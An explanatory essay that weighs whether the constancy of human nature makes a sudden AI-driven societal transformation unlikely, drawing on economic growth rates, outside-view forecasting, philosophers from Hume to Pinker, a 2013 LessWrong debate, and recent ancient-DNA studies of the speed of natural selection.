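# Does the slow change of human nature count against a sudden technological transformation?

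## What is being compared: human nature, ways of living and the pace of technology

A technological singularity is a proposed period of technological change so fast that it remakes society within years. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades mainly science fiction writers and futurists discussed it. In 2026 the heads of large companies began to say that one was under way. The founders of the payments company Stripe wrote to their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 (Kahn, *Welcome to the singularity*, 2026). In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year.

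People who doubt that AI will suddenly transform society often argue from history rather than computer science. They say that people two thousand years ago loved, feared and schemed much as people do now, and that no past society became unrecognisable overnight, so the next century will probably feel familiar too. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is fundamentally more about how technology changes over time than about the machines themselves.

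### The argument

The reply has two premises. The first is that human nature has never changed abruptly, and the second is that society changes fundamentally only when human nature changes. The conclusion is that a sudden transformation of society is unlikely. Several writers hold some version of this argument, including the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey in a short essay for the website Edge.

The argument's first premise is about the past and its conclusion is about the future, so it also needs the assumption that whatever has kept human nature steady so far will keep doing so for the next century or so. That seems fairly safe if nobody starts to redesign human genes or brains on a large scale.

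The second premise is weaker, because "fundamentally" can mean two things. If a fundamental change is a change in what people feel and want, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is then compatible with machines doing all the work and people living to 150. If a fundamental change is a change in how people live or what they have, the conclusion is much more interesting, but the premise becomes a factual claim that historical evidence could refute.

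### Four things that can change

At least four things might differ between the world of a farmer in Roman Italy two thousand years ago and that of an office worker in a city today, and each can change at its own speed.

Human nature, in the narrow sense that matters here, is the set of inherited dispositions of thought, emotion and motive that people share across cultures. Both the farmer and the office worker worry about their children, resent a neighbour who cheats and care what others think of them. If someone could carry the farmer's newborn daughter to the modern city and bring her up there, she would presumably grow up able to do the office job. (Whether genes have shifted at all over the eighty or so generations between the two is a question for geneticists.)

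Ways of living are habits, beliefs, institutions and daily activities. The farmer works by daylight and season, beside his family, and makes offerings to household gods. The office worker works set hours with people she is not related to and spends most of the day reading and writing. These differences don't require different inherited dispositions, since the transplanted newborn would pick up the modern way of living by growing up in it. Ways of living can also change while little else does. A descendant of the farmer might have converted to Christianity and gone on ploughing the same field for the same harvest.

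Material conditions are measurable circumstances such as income, population, lifespan, energy use and literacy. The farmer probably could not read, relied on muscle and firewood for nearly all his energy, and could expect to bury some of his children. These conditions can also change on their own. An epidemic that kills a third of a district leaves each survivor with more land, so the survivors may eat better while farming as before.

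An economy's growth rate is how fast it expands, which is separate from how rich it already is. World product, the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year, grew by a small fraction of one percent a year in the farmer's time and has grown by about 3 percent a year in recent decades. An office worker in a country where growth stopped ten years ago is still far richer than the farmer. In the first year of a boom, by contrast, the growth rate has already jumped, but hardly anyone's daily life has changed.

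Someone who thinks that nothing important has changed since Rome may be right about human dispositions, while someone who thinks that almost everything has changed may be right about living standards.

### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" has three main meanings. It can mean accelerating change, in which technology improves exponentially or faster; a prediction horizon, beyond which nobody can forecast events because superhuman minds are driving them; or an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine uses and found these three to be the major groups. One of the rarer uses is progress that literally becomes infinite, which few if any writers find plausible.

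People who announce that the singularity has begun may therefore be claiming less than they seem to. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did so in July 2026, the threshold was AI's ability to improve itself, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). AI could cross that threshold while daily life outside the AI companies stays much the same. The argument from human nature is a reply to the bolder claim that all of society will be remade within years.

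It also fits some versions of that claim better than others. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book made the term popular, expects people to merge with computers, which would change human nature and so satisfy the sceptic's second premise. The version put forward by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, does not require such a change. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) draws an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of trial at much higher speed would exceed humans by a similar margin. In Vinge's view, slow biological change has not limited the pace of invention since people began to think ahead, and it would not limit the machines either.

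### The timeline

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time everyone lived by foraging (hunting and gathering wild food). The farming transition, the shift from foraging to agriculture, began about 12,000 years ago and happened independently in several regions. The Industrial Revolution, the shift to sustained growth in output per person, began in Britain in the eighteenth century or somewhat earlier.

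| Period | Began about | Generations of 25 years | Share of our species' history |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 12,000 | 100% |
| Farming | 12,000 years ago | 480 | 4% |
| Industry | 250 years ago | 10 | 0.08% |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, treat farming and industry as the two most extreme technological transformations in history. They judge that electricity and the internal combustion engine changed a great deal, but that neither changed the nature of civilisation as farming did or raised measures of human well-being as sharply as the Industrial Revolution did. A comparison that starts in Rome includes the Industrial Revolution but not the beginning of farming, which came ten thousand years earlier than Rome.

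### Doubling time

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size after *t* years, so it doubles when *t* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). For small growth rates, this is about 70 divided by the yearly growth rate in percent.

An economy growing at 0.1 percent a year takes about 700 years to double, and one growing at 3 percent takes about 23. Economists who write about AI sometimes discuss "explosive growth" of around 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, at which an economy would double in about 2.6 years. (The shortcut gives 2.3 because it is less accurate at high rates.) Over a life of seventy years, the 0.1 percent economy grows by 7 percent, which nobody would notice. The 3 percent economy becomes about eight times as large, an increase that takes eight years at 30 percent.

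A break in growth comes when the doubling time shortens. At a steady growth rate, however high, each doubling takes as long as the one before, so there is no break.

### Three tests of suddenness

Whether a change was sudden depends on what one compares it with, and three comparisons come up again and again in this debate.

A change passes **the trend test**, and counts as a discontinuity, if it went much faster over a stated period than the earlier trend would predict. If an economy has been growing at 0.1 percent a year, a forecaster would expect it to be about a tenth larger after a century, so a doubling in that time would be a clear break. The result can depend on how much of the past goes into the trend. If the trend is drawn from several decades in which growth had already begun to pick up, the same doubling might look like a continuation. The Industrial Revolution appears as a break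 on a very long view. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output and the capacity to make war from 2000 BCE onwards, and both curves turn sharply upwards in the industrial period, even on logarithmic scales, which compress large increases.

**The lifetime test** is whether most of a change fits within one human life, say seventy years, so that a person could remember the old world and live in the new one. Sandberg notes that a singularity might be fast or slow on several timescales, from that of computers to that of history. A lifetime is the timescale that matters to anyone choosing a trade or raising a child, and it also shapes what people expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), summarised one school of thought as holding that people intuitively expect about as much change as they have already lived through. If so, someone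 who has known only decades of little change will expect more of the same, even if rapid change is coming.

**The foresight test** is whether well-informed people a few decades earlier could have seen the change coming, in its general kind and at roughly the right date. The limit of a few decades is needed because almost any change, even a slow one, is unforeseeable from two thousand years away, as the internet was for the Romans in Humphrey's example. The useful evidence is what most informed people expected, which is harder to recover than the forecasts of a few famous individuals. One person's correct guess does not settle much. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would go to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human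 intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and warned in the same essay that it might still come as a great surprise.

An event can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a region took two thousand years to go from foraging to farming, the change would be abrupt compared with the nearly 300,000 years of foraging before it, but almost invisible to anyone who lived through part of it. A singularity would easily pass the lifetime test if it came within years. A transformation spread over 150 years would fail that test, though it would still be very quick by the standards of the species.

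### Base rates and the outside view

The sceptic concludes that a sudden transformation is "unlikely". That judgement rests on a style of forecasting that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned to respect after getting a forecast badly wrong.

In the 1970s Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of work, each member wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished its book eight years later.

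The team's own guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself, such as the chapters already written. The expert's second answer gave them an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Those cases, here the earlier teams, are called the reference class. The base rate is how often something happened in the reference class, here a 40 percent rate of failure, and forecasters use it as a starting estimate for the new case.

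Kahneman calls the outside view's near-perfect accuracy on that occasion a fluke. Better evidence comes from experiments. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross found that people were too optimistic about when they would finish various tasks. People based their predictions on plans and neglected relevant past experience.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives a formula for combining the inside view with the outside view. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways have cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation between such forecasts and actual costs is 0.6. The corrected estimate starts at the average and moves 60 percent of the way towards the planners' figure: 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. If such forecasts were less reliable, the correlation would be lower and the estimate would stay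 closer to the average.

The sceptic takes an outside view of the singularity. Past centuries form the reference class, and hardly any of them contain a sudden remaking of society, so the sceptic starts with a low estimate of the chance of one in the next century. Forecasters who reason from what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving take an inside view. The sceptic's obvious weak point is the choice of reference class, which is disputed. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* recommends a class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for real comparison, and concedes that this is harder to find when a project involves new technology. It also concedes that an outside view may miss outcomes without precedent. Analysts had 46 comparable rail projects when they used the method to check the budget of a planned tram line in Edinburgh, whereas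 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's class of the most extreme transformations has two members.

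## The argument that people stay the same, so the future will be familiar

Most writers who expect a familiar future argue from human nature and don't count past transformations. Around 2000, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Life in the Fourth Millennium* that the world a thousand years later would "not be unrecognizably exotic", because human nature would stay constant while everything else changed.

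Pinker argued that the mind comes with concepts for space, time, small numbers, living things and other minds, with emotions such as guilt and curiosity, and with instincts to communicate. He thought evolution would radically change these traits only if people with some trait had more babies worldwide for thousands of generations. Genetic engineering could be quicker, but he doubted that the public would accept it for babies when it objected to genetically modified soybeans.

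Pinker concluded from this that the mind would shape information technology more than the technology reshaped the mind. Computers had spread because their designers made them suit people. Windows and icons give a visual, tool-using primate pretend objects to handle, although the machine itself processes only ones and zeros. Pinker expected this to continue, with machines that understood speech, recognised faces and carried out people's wishes with some common sense. That was a good forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. If engineers adapt machines to people, people don't have to change to use them, so a new machine may spread faster.

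Pinker's forecast for schools has a similar problem. He thought education would always be "a tough slog", because our minds take easily to speech but not to writing and calculation. That was presumably just as true in Roman times, when few people could read, yet most adults in the world now can.

Pinker accepts that the past contains enormous changes. He opens his essay by remarking that the modern world would have been inconceivable to earlier people, and he lists the retreat of slavery, despotism and blood feuds among the reasons. He also admits that people have wrongly called war, racial segregation and the political inequality of women inevitable products of human nature. So by his own account, one "revolution in the human condition" has already happened without a change in human nature, and observers have been bad at telling which arrangements human nature requires.

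Nicholas Humphrey goes further in his answer to Edge's annual question, which that year was about developments that would change everything. He imagines that Romans brought into the present would be amazed by the science but would soon recognise the politics, crime, love, religion and heroism. He concludes that nothing has ever changed everything, and that only a genetic alteration of human nature could. As long as people reproduce by sex, he says, each generation "goes back to square one".

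Changing "everything" is a very demanding standard. The Industrial Revolution did not meet it, since Victorians still fell in love and stole from one another.

The science writer John Horgan also replied to Edge, in a later year, with the column *What's the Biggest Science News?* in Scientific American. Many of the nearly 200 contributors had named advances that they thought would transform humanity. Horgan pointed out that the chemist J. D. Bernal had made a similar prediction in 1929, when he foresaw people redesigning their bodies and perhaps ending up as beings of light. Science had advanced a great deal since then, and people still loved, grieved, aged and died. This record of failed predictions gives some reason to distrust the next one of the same kind. But Horgan also mocked the claim that clever machines would make humans obsolete, and people's resistance to redesigning themselves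 has little bearing on that claim.

### Hume, the Durants and Marx

The idea that people are always the same is much older than the argument about technology. Its best-known statement is in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that human actions follow from motives as regularly as physical effects follow from causes. He wrote that anyone who wanted to understand the Greeks and Romans should study the French and the English. He also wrote that if a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, listeners would know at once that he was lying, just as if he had described centaurs.

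Hume thought that human motives stay constant while manners differ between ages and countries. He attributed the differences to custom and education, which "mould the human mind from its infancy". He thought history was useful because it shows the same motives at work in very different circumstances.

Hume also compared the men described by Polybius and Tacitus with the earth and water that Aristotle examined, because he thought neither had changed. This comparison undermines the use of Hume to predict a familiar future, since people can find new uses for something that stays the same. Water in 1748 was the same as in Aristotle's time, but people had since learned to use it in steam engines, which had been pumping out English mines for more than thirty years.

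In *Is Progress Real?*, the historians Will and Ariel Durant (1968) started from Hume's premise but reached a quite different conclusion from Humphrey's. They saw no substantial change in human nature in historical times, so they were tempted to dismiss inventions as "new means of achieving old ends", such as acquiring goods, finding mates and winning wars. They also doubted that people had become happier. Yet they decided that progress, defined as increasing control over the environment, was real. Their evidence included the lifespan of white Europeans and Americans, which they said had tripled in three centuries (doubled is probably more accurate).

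The Durants explained how this could happen without any change in the newborn. Infants are no healthier, better or wiser at birth than they used to be, but they enter a society with a richer stock of knowledge and art. That is a good reply to Humphrey's remark about square one. Each baby starts again with the old dispositions but inherits the schools, libraries and machines around it, unless something interrupts their transmission. The Durants thought a century's interruption would be enough to end civilisation.

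Marx, in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), took the opposite view, that "all history is nothing but a continuous transformation of human nature". The French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon had called economic competition a necessity of the human soul. Marx replied that the French had established competition in the eighteenth century because of the needs of the time, and that other needs could lead them to abolish it. In a better-known passage, he wrote that when people change how they earn their living, they change all their social relations, so that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist.

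Marx's slogan about the hand-mill oversimplifies, since Rome had hand-mills but no feudal lords. His disagreement with Hume is also partly about words. Hume would have used "custom" for much of what Marx called human nature, and Marx offers no evidence that human nature in the narrow sense of inherited dispositions has changed. The substantive disagreement is over how much of social life those fixed dispositions explain. If Marx was right, Proudhon mistook an arrangement he had grown up with for a fixed feature of the human species, a mistake that Pinker admits others have made.

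### The 2013 exchange on LessWrong

The two sides argued most directly on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future*, by a user called katydee (2013), sorted views of the century from 2013 to 2113 into two kinds. In a "new future", an event such as an intelligence explosion or human extinction permanently changes human experience, and later historians consider the century at least as important as the invention of farming. In a "business-as-usual future", there is no intelligence explosion. AI automates more tasks slowly and predictably, nations occasionally collapse as they always have, and daily life stays much the same. katydee thought that past cases seemed to favour business as usual, but conceded that this was far from a textbook example of forecasting from past cases.

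The main critic, whom another commenter identifies as Carl Shulman, asked why the post mentioned farming and left out the Industrial Revolution. For living conditions to stay as they were, Shulman argued, the pace of progress would have to collapse. Simply projecting economic growth forward gave a world more than 30 times richer by 2100. (That implies growth of about 4 percent a year. At 3 percent the world would be about 13 times richer, which is hardly business as usual either.)

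katydee replied that conditions had been more or less the same since the Roman Empire. Life had improved by many measures, but those measures missed what mattered because of the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people to get used to better circumstances and end up about as happy as before. Shulman answered with a long list of differences between the Roman world and the present. Some of them came with rough numbers:

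| Measure | Change since Roman times, according to Shulman |
|---|---|
| World population | 20 times larger |
| Income per person | 20 times larger (about 100 times in rich countries) |
| Total world wealth | 400 times larger |
| Life expectancy | 3 times as long |
| Speed of travel around the Mediterranean | hundreds to thousands of times faster |
| Cost of arithmetic | more than a trillion times cheaper |

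Shulman added that most Romans were farmers working long hours to feed themselves, while most people now do jobs that were rare or did not exist then. Plague and famine no longer threaten most of the world. People are taller and keep their teeth, and far more of them can read.

These are a forum commenter's round figures, and some items on the list are weak. For example, Shulman claimed that people now have less cortisol, a stress hormone, but there are no measurements from living Romans. Still, no plausible correction would bring the figures for modern income or population close to Roman levels. A bigger limitation is that the list compares only two dates, so it refutes the claim that little has changed but doesn't show whether the change was sudden.

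Shulman then asked what made farming special, because the changes since Rome had also raised population density, changed governments and given people new daily activities. Farming did not even make the average person richer, and it often left people shorter. katydee conceded the point and called farming a convenient starting date for "society as we know it".

It was still unclear what would count as a fundamental change. Shulman pointed out that people with enhanced intelligence would still eat, talk and have sex, so it was hard to see why enhancement should count if none of the changes since Rome did. katydee's examples of fundamental change included a singularity, human extinction and a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation. katydee also counted important new emotions or social structures if they dramatically changed what it was like to be a person, and said that cheap, safe drugs that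 kept people very happy for long periods would "certainly" qualify.

Shulman objected that this concept of change was gerrymandered, and called it "a light shade of grue". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same observations can fit several patterns. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but a person who projects the second pattern will expect emeralds first examined after the date to be blue. Shulman argued similarly that "no fundamental change since Rome" fits the past only because katydee's definition leaves out wealth, lifespan, energy, population and technology. Yet the same definition includes mood-lifting drugs, which would be a natural extension of existing biology. A forecaster ought to combine many ways of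 dividing up the past and give less weight to contrived ones. Shulman thought this one deserved little weight in predicting such things as the course of AI research.

katydee turned the charge around. The question was whether human experience had changed, and a concept of human experience that took in computation and the strength of materials looked like the gerrymandered one. By then, katydee said, they were playing "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning its own set of comparable cases. (Users of the forum had fought a similar match in 2010.) The two agreed to leave it there.

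Shulman and katydee were each right about a different forecast. The price of arithmetic doesn't matter for predicting how it will feel to lose a friend in 2113. But katydee had defined the business-as-usual future partly by the absence of an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about machines. The inner lives of Romans are poor evidence about that claim, so Shulman had the stronger argument about a singularity.

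Other commenters doubted that experience had stayed the same, even on katydee's terms. Vaniver asked readers how many close relatives they had lost by age 18 and how many hours a day they spent on manual labour. Vaniver agreed that human nature had changed only a little, and that Rome also had overweight urban clerks. But a society with many clerks and few farmers is very different from one with many farmers and few clerks. Another commenter, a parent, expected to grieve as Darwin did if a child died of scarlet fever, but thought such a death extremely unlikely because the disease is now easy to treat. The grief is the same as in Darwin's day, but far fewer people go through it.

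As evidence, katydee cited the fact that ancient authors wrote about the same concerns as people today. One commenter also objected that most ancient people could not write, so their authors are an unrepresentative sample. A modern city dweller who feels at home with a Roman author may have learned only that educated city dwellers resemble one another. The objection also applies to Hume, whose examples of ancient testimony come from historians such as Polybius and Tacitus.

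### Identity and reason

Some writers believe that AI will change what it is to be human. The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, argued this in The Free Press in May 2025, with Balwit writing in a personal capacity. In *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI*, which promoted the essay for the publication, Bari Weiss (2025) described its subject as the deepest identity crisis humanity had ever faced.

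The extracts in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog, are more personal. Balwit used to take pride in writing 2,000 good words an hour, a skill that AI had made obsolete. She still wrote better than the models but expected them to overtake her soon. At home she sometimes asked the model hard questions that she would once have asked her partner, and she found this eerie. Cowen, a 63-year-old tenured professor, did not fear for his job but asked himself every day how he would stay relevant.

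Humphrey could take all this as vindication. Balwit's discomfort comes from pride in a skill, from love, and from a wish to be useful to other people, and a Roman scribe would have understood each of them. But the things a person can be proud of or needed for have changed. Cowen's later remarks also fit this reading, because he predicts upheaval on the basis of a fixed feature of human psychology. Fortune (2026) reported in May his view that people who lose status suffer more than those who gain it, and that for professionals the loss of status would hurt more than the loss of income.

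"Human nature" can also refer to reason, since philosophers have long defined the human being as the rational animal. In this sense, a machine that reasoned as well as people do might threaten what sets humans apart even if no human disposition changed. A sceptic who shows that jealousy and parental love are permanent has not addressed this possibility.

### Where the word "change" shifts

Of these writers, Humphrey comes closest to stating outright the premise the argument depends on, that society changes fundamentally only when human nature does. Pinker argues more cautiously that because human nature is constant, people would recognise the future. But a recognisable future can still be radically different. A forager from 20,000 years ago would recognise a quarrel between sisters in a modern city, but almost nothing else there.

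How far the argument reaches depends on what is supposed to change:

| Meaning of "fundamental change" | Has it happened since Roman times? | Does constant human nature rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| New inherited dispositions | Hardly, according to Humphrey and Hume | Yes, by definition |
| New kinds of feeling | katydee thought not | Probably |
| A different mix of experiences, such as fewer bereaved parents | Yes | No |
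| New ways of living | Yes | No |
| New material conditions | Yes | No |

The sceptic uses evidence about the top two rows to draw a conclusion about the bottom two. Someone reasoning this way in 1750 would have predicted that Britain would stay familiar for the next two centuries. They would have been right about love and envy but badly wrong about work, travel and population.

The constancy of human nature says little about whether machines will suddenly transform the world, but it can count against a singularity that changes people themselves. Suppose a forecaster puts the odds of a sudden, machine-driven transformation this century at 1 to 9, then learns for certain that human nature will stay constant throughout. To update, the forecaster multiplies the odds by the probability of constancy if the transformation happens, divided by its probability if it doesn't. If machines do the transforming,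 both probabilities might be 0.95, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. Kurzweil, however, expects a singularity in which people merge with computers. If constancy had only a 0.2 probability in that case, and 0.95 otherwise, odds of 1 to 9 would fall to about 1 to 43. These numbers are invented for illustration.

### The strongest version

A better argument is that human nature may limit how fast a society adopts even very capable machines, as long as people decide what to buy, permit and vote for. People distrust strangers and unfamiliar risks, defend their status, and like dealing with others face to face. Pinker makes part of this argument when he predicts that online life will expand only until the lost pleasure of company outweighs the convenience. A commenter on *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* came closer by suggesting that technology can probably develop no faster than the most privileged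 and technically minded people can absorb within a lifetime. But the commenter made an exception for a singularity or a massive adoption of AI, which is the case in dispute.

Institutions may be harder to change quickly than individuals. In a talk on life after human-level AI, Cowen expected the renewal of institutions to speed up and wondered how well people would do it. He asked the audience to imagine rebuilding the United Kingdom today, and asked whether they could do it as well as its original builders. A society that doubts it could might well choose to go slowly, though faster rivals might force it to speed up.

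This version of the argument is about speed, so historical evidence could refute it. The people who left their fields for factories during the Industrial Revolution had the same dispositions as everyone else, so whatever resistance those dispositions produce was present then too. That resistance did not prevent the transformation and at most slowed it. For the sceptic to be right, it would have to make the next transformation take generations instead of years, even when engineers design the machines to require as little of people as possible.

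## Genetic evidence on how fast people have changed

The sceptic's first premise, that human nature has never changed abruptly, is partly a claim about genes. Until recently, geneticists could test that claim only by looking for traces of past evolution in living people's DNA. They can now read DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons and see which variants became more or less common, and roughly when.

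### How fast natural selection works

Directional selection is natural selection that steadily pushes a gene variant to become more or less common, because people who carry it leave more or fewer surviving children. Suppose each copy of a variant leaves 1 percent more copies in the next generation than the alternative does. If *p* is the variant's share of all copies in the population, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by 1 percent each generation. To go from 10 to 90 percent, the odds have to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81:

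generations = ln 81 / ln 1.01 ≈ 440

At 28 years per generation, that is roughly 12,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. With a 5 percent advantage, it takes 90 generations, or about 2,500 years.

A new mutation takes longer to spread because it starts from a single copy. In a population of 10,000 people, who carry 20,000 copies of each gene, a variant with a 1 percent advantage takes about 775 generations to reach 10 percent, and most such variants die out by chance first. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* points out that mixing between populations can shorten this time, since newcomers may bring a useful variant that is already fairly common among them.

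### The 2007 claim that evolution had sped up

*Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by the anthropologists John Hawks, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending with two colleagues, argued that selection had accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years. When a variant spreads quickly, a long stretch of neighbouring DNA spreads with it. Reshuffling breaks up the stretch over the generations, so its length gives a rough age for the variant. The team found hundreds of these stretches in living people. If selection had always produced them at that rate, it would have left people today with less than a tenth of their actual genetic diversity, so the team concluded that the rate must have risen. The University of Wisconsin's announcement (Mattmiller, 2007) gave Hawks's estimate that selection in the past 5,000 years had been roughly 100 times as fast as in any other period.

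The team proposed two causes. Farming, crowding and migration had exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates, so different variants became useful. There were also far more people, which meant far more mutations for selection to work on. In *our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks compares this to breeding livestock, where a larger herd gives the breeder more to choose from. Collins writes in *Accelerating adaptive evolution in humans* that the ages of the variants fit the population explanation, because they peak earlier in Africa, which had the larger population before farming.

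Cochran and Harpending presented the argument to general readers in their 2009 book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Some reviewers thought it raised good questions but relied on discredited views. Others said it oversimplified history and treated race as more real than it is.

The ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, which should have given a moderately useful variant time to become almost universal in one group while staying rare in the other. Hardly any variants have that pattern, and chance alone could explain those that do. Many geneticists therefore thought that directional selection had been weak or rare for a very long time. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks also acknowledges that past migrations might have inflated the count in the 2007 estimate, and that the method could not detect selection on variants that were already common.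 He was not sure that the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth.

### Ancient DNA from West Eurasia

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, April 2026) provided a far better test. It analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Middle East within the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. It included new data for about 10,000 of the ancient people.

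The hard part was telling selection apart from migration and chance. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Reich*, Reich, the geneticist who heads the laboratory, gives the example of herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian seas. They spread into Europe about 4,500 years ago and contributed 40 to 80 percent of the DNA of later populations. Their arrival changed the frequency of almost every variant, whether or not it was useful.

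The team predicts how common a variant should be in each group from how closely the people in the data are related to one another, with some allowance for random fluctuation. The researchers then add a steady trend over time, the same in all places, and check whether the prediction improves. Reich describes ancient West Eurasia as an archipelago of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few centuries between migrations. If a variant gradually becomes more common in Britain, Hungary and Italy alike, selection is the likely reason.

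Height shows how much the correction matters. Variants that make people taller seemed to have changed in frequency far more than chance could explain, but the trend disappeared after the correction.

The usual threshold for statistical significance would have let through too many false positives, so the team needed a stricter one. Variants with higher selection scores were more likely to affect some measured trait in living people, up to a score where the likelihood levelled off at about five times that of random variants. This pattern did not appear when the team simulated population histories without directional selection. They set the threshold at the score where the levelling off began.

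Akbari and colleagues found 479 separate places in the genome where they put the probability of directional selection above 99 percent. Five earlier searches had found 38 candidates in total outside the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes, and only 18 of those passed the new test. The team projects that there are at least 3,800 cases in all. Even so, directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of the changes in variant frequencies. Chance, migration and fluctuating pressures account for the rest.

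Most of this selection was slow. The median strength outside the HLA region was 0.86 percent, on a scale where 1 percent means change half as fast as 1 percent in the worked example above. At the median strength, a variant would take about 30,000 years to rise from a frequency of 10 percent to 90 percent. The most strongly selected variant outside the HLA region would take about 6,000 years.

Selection also changed direction. A variant that greatly raises the risk of severe tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent. It may have protected people against some other disease until tuberculosis became widespread. Reversals like this help explain why Europeans and East Asians have so few absolute differences, because a variant that rises and then falls never becomes universal.

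The other part of the explanation is that selection really did speed up. It acted more strongly on immune and metabolic genes in the Bronze Age, which began about 5,000 years ago, than in earlier periods. The team found no sign of a similar increase for psychiatric traits. Findings about the time before farming could still change, because the team expects additional genomes more than 8,000 years old to add the most to its search.

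The 2026 data support the main claim of 2007, at least for one part of the world. The totals are also surprisingly close. The 2007 team guessed that selection had affected about one gene in seven, and Hawks calculates that 3,800 cases would correspond to about one in six. The match is probably partly luck, since the two studies covered different periods and could detect different kinds of selection. The new data fit less well with the explanation that larger populations sped up change by supplying more new mutations. At most a third of the favoured variants look like new mutations that spread steadily from the start, and the rest were mostly old variants that became useful when conditions changed.

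The evidence is no longer limited to one region. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues applied the same method to DNA from 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. They found 40 signals of selection, again concentrated in immune and metabolic traits, and the pattern closely resembled that in the west. Skin colour was an exception, because most of the lightening in East Asia happened before farming. Africa will be harder to study, since DNA survives poorly in hot climates.

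### Behaviour and cognition

A sceptic could accept all the evidence so far and still hold the first premise, because immunity is not part of human nature. The findings on behaviour are more relevant but much harder to interpret.

Few of the 479 strong signals concern behaviour. We would expect this even if selection had acted on behaviour, because thousands of variants with tiny effects influence most behavioural traits, and selection changes the frequency of each too little to detect. The researchers therefore used polygenic scores, which add up many variants, weighting each by its association with a trait in living people. They calculated these scores for ancient people and tested whether the scores had changed in a consistent direction over time.

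Several traits had changed. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ today. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The last column gives the long-run change as an average per seventy-year lifetime.

| Trait that the score predicts today | Change over 10,000 years | Average change per lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 | +0.013 |
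| Household income | +1.12 | +0.008 |
| Body fat | −1.04 | −0.007 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 | +0.005 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | −0.005 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | +0.004 |

The trends are probably not an artefact of European migrations. For schooling, the team repeated the test with genetic associations measured in East Asia, which has a separate migration history, and found the same trend. Studies comparing relatives within families gave weaker support.

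It is much less clear what selection was favouring, since there are no school records or intelligence tests from the Bronze Age. The variants that raise the schooling score overlap heavily with those that lower the scores for diabetes-related traits, so selection may have acted mainly on metabolism. Reich told Dwarkesh that the schooling score is closely tied to the age at which women have their first child, and that its signal disappears once researchers control for that age. He speculates that selection favoured a general tendency to defer gratification.

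The scores may also be inaccurate for ancient people. They rely on variants that tend to occur together in modern populations, and Hawks warns that this may not have been so in the past. Reich mentions that European hunter-gatherers are three standard deviations below the modern average on the score for intelligence tests. Taken literally, that would put a typical forager below more than 99 percent of people today, which is hard to believe of people who lived by their knowledge of plants, animals and weather. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, an official account of the research, cautions that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

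Polygenic scores are also an imperfect measure of human nature in the narrow sense, because they track variants that some people have and others lack. Nearly everyone has the dispositions that interest Humphrey and Pinker, such as love for one's children or resentment of cheats, and these presumably depend largely on DNA that hardly varies. Selection could make a population somewhat more patient on average without adding or removing any emotion. Even if the average shifted by a full standard deviation, it would still be well within the population's original range.

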